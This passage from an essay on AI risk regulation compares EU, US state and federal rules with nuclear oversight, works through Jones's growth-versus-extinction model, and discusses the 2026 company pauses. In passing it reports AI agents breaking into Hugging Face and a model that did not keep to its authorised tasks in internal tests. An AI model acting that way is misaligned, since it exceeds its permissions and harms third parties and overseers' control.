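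The European Union has the largest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. For a company with sales of 50 billion dollars, the maximum fine is 1.5 billion dollars. That is tiny compared with the damage from a disaster, but the Commission can impose it for failing to assess the risks, even if no one has been hurt. A fine that a company expects to pay next year may influence it more than a liability that exceeds its assets and will probably never arise.

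US states have acted before Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has turned to outside audits. How much an audit protects the public depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, the company still chooses how much risk other people bear.

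At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, but no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, and neither depends on how much danger the company has caused.

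None of these rules sets a maximum permitted probability of disaster, specifies how much developers must spend, or applies the British test of gross disproportion. They mostly require companies to describe what they are doing and let others examine it. This is a useful basis for a stricter duty, but the owner of a reactor has to do much more.

### What the nuclear industry did for itself

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from across the American nuclear industry to inspect each power station. After Three Mile Island, the power companies realised that one badly run station could destroy public confidence in all of them, and they founded INPO in December 1979. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters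 at the University of Bath, reports in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979.

Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, separates two jobs of regulation. One is learning about new dangers and how to avoid them, which he thinks the nuclear industry did well because it had the best experts. The other is imposing binding rules and punishing companies that break them. He wants AI developers to build a consortium for the first job, starting with the few large American companies. It would employ its own engineers, since developers won't lend out their best people or let rivals see their secrets. He thinks the evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to embed in its offices are a similar idea but lack the necessary independence.

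Price-Anderson helped to make INPO work by giving every operator a financial reason to care about the worst-run station in the country, since each might have to contribute after an accident anywhere. The regulator mattered as well. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years without much result when, in 1987, the NRC shut it after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. With the station still shut, INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

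Bhardwaj draws the same lesson and would have the state back any private scheme. He also warns that companies can use safety as an excuse to keep out new competitors. Victor thinks the American government has largely lost the ability to make credible threats, which he calls perhaps the biggest problem for AI today. If he is right, AI companies could most easily copy the part of the nuclear system that is least likely to work by itself.

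The industries also differ in how much their companies compete, which neither writer discusses. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated. A company in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to prevent a valve from sticking, and it couldn't take the other's customers if a reactor there closed. An AI company can gain customers from a rival's accident, as long as the accident doesn't frighten people away from AI altogether. So AI developers share an interest in preventing disasters but have much less interest in helping each other with ordinary failures, which are the ones inspectors learn from.

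### Leaving it unbuilt

The Dutch can't prevent storm surges, but a country can decide against nuclear power, as Austria did. It had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and the reactor never started. Austria lost the money it had spent and the electricity the reactor would have generated, but it avoided all risk from the reactor.

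Refusing a technology can also cause deaths. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors by 2022, and shut the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal-fired stations had replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Anyone who wants to leave AI unbuilt has to compare the risk avoided with the benefits lost, and those benefits could be far larger than nuclear power's.

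Charles Jones had examined this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), before he turned to how much to spend on safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the simplest version. People can switch on an AI that makes incomes grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk of extinction δ. They decide in advance how long to leave it on. As they get richer, extra income adds less to their lives and survival matters more, so they should switch it off when

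value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g / δ

The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, according to surveys. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for the left-hand side to reach 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 5, and they should never start using it because the left-hand side is already higher.

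How long to run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the ratio reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times richer than today. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33 per cent. Jones also considered people who gain less from each doubling than from the one before, so that their wellbeing approaches a ceiling. If that ceiling is about a sixth above today's level, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4.4 per cent. Economists can't tell from everyday choices which assumption is right, because nobody has lived in a world where everyone is 55 times richer than a typical American is now.

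### How much risk the benefits could justify

Jones's fuller model offers a single choice, to deploy AI for ever or never. All the danger comes at the start. The highest risk worth accepting, which Jones calls the cut-off, is

cut-off risk = 1 − (value of the future without AI / value of the future with AI)

A simplified version of Jones's model counts only a person alive today, who has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and gives each later year 1 per cent less weight than the one before. Incomes grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. With AI, they either grow by 10 per cent a year or become infinite at once, which economists call a singularity. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate. His full model includes later generations too, so his figures may not match these exactly.

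| How extra income affects wellbeing | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same | 36% | Any risk below 100% | 59% | Any risk below 100% |
| Ceiling a sixth above today | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Ceiling a twelfth above today | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite money justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one, because people are then weighing lives against lives. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate at which this person discounts the future from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, which makes the future a third more valuable. The person would accept a 25 per cent chance of dying now for that gain alone.

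These cut-offs are far higher than any standard for dams or reactors. A cut-off of 4.9 per cent is the risk at which deploying AI is no better than never having it. A 4 per cent risk is below that cut-off, but that doesn't make it acceptable if another year of work would reduce it to 2 per cent. The largest cut-offs also assume that AI would halve the death rate immediately, and nobody has shown that it could.

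The person in the table is an average, too. A seriously ill 80-year-old has more to gain from medical progress this decade, and less to lose from extinction, than a ten-year-old. A model with one planner also leaves out how the risks and benefits are divided among people. Those who accept the risk should get the benefits, but a company's owners could collect much of the gain while everybody shares the danger.

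### What a delay costs

The Forum post adds a third option to Jones's model, which is to delay building AI. It assumes that AI brings 30 per cent growth with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and that a six-month pause for safety research lowers the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of the cases the post examines, the pause does slightly more harm than good because people wait longer for the benefits. It helps when people continue to value extra income for a long time and either care a lot about the distant future or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 per cent. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4 per cent to a gain of 3.27 per cent.

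The post also estimates the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by about 10 per cent for each year of waiting. In two cases, the original search found pauses of 5 and 13 years, which bring the risk down to 0.6 and 0.27 per cent. According to a correction added in August 2025, that search missed better solutions, and new code finds worthwhile pauses where the original found none. In both exercises, waiting is valuable only if somebody uses the time well.

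Counting deaths gives a rougher but more intuitive comparison. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or 0.375 per cent of everyone alive. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. McAleese's guess of 1 point per year is above this threshold, but 0.1 points would not be, although it was enough when the only harm counted from delay was exposure to other catastrophes. If AI cut deaths by 5 per cent instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 0.0375 points, and both figures would exceed it.

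### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies voluntarily paused some of their work for short periods, so a sceptic can no longer say that they never would. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the part of training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

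OpenAI went further after the internet-filter incident of 20 September. It announced that it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

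So delay is technically easy. A developer can stop a training run in a day and, unlike the Austrians, keep what it has already built. But these pauses came only after incidents, and they lasted weeks, while the delays in Jones's model and the Forum post last years. The companies also decided when to start and stop. There is no public estimate of how much the pauses lowered the risk, so it is impossible to say whether they were worth their cost.

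They also each stopped only one company. Two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its model, Google announced a new one, though with restricted access at first. Anthropic had released one the week before. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company with such a policy is least likely to pause when competition is closest.

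### Why a lone pause costs so much

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month pause by all the leading AI developers would cost each of them $3 billion in delayed sales. A company that pauses alone loses $15 billion, because many of its customers leave. But $12 billion of that goes to its rivals, so society loses only $3 billion. If the lone pause lowers the expected damage from a disaster by $5 billion, it benefits society, but the company will still refuse to do it.

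An order that applies to every developer removes the 12 billion from the calculation, but some resistance would remain, since a company whose liability is limited by its assets may not think the pause is worth even 3 billion. So competition is only part of the explanation, and a monopolist could be careless too. As with rival countries, a pause by one company could raise the risk if its customers go to a less careful developer.

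The companies could agree to slow down, as Amodei has suggested, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products is hard to distinguish from a cartel. It would raise the price of the models they already sell, which competition authorities exist to prevent. A government could permit a narrow agreement about safety or impose the delay itself, but it would still have to deal with developers abroad, whom neither an American agreement nor an American order would bind.

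Nuclear regulators have ordered this kind of stop. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC shut five reactors in the eastern United States because of an error in the calculations of how their pipes would behave in an earthquake. No earthquake had happened, and the chance of one during the repairs was small. The owners had to buy electricity elsewhere at a higher price, but they kept their customers, who couldn't move to a competitor.
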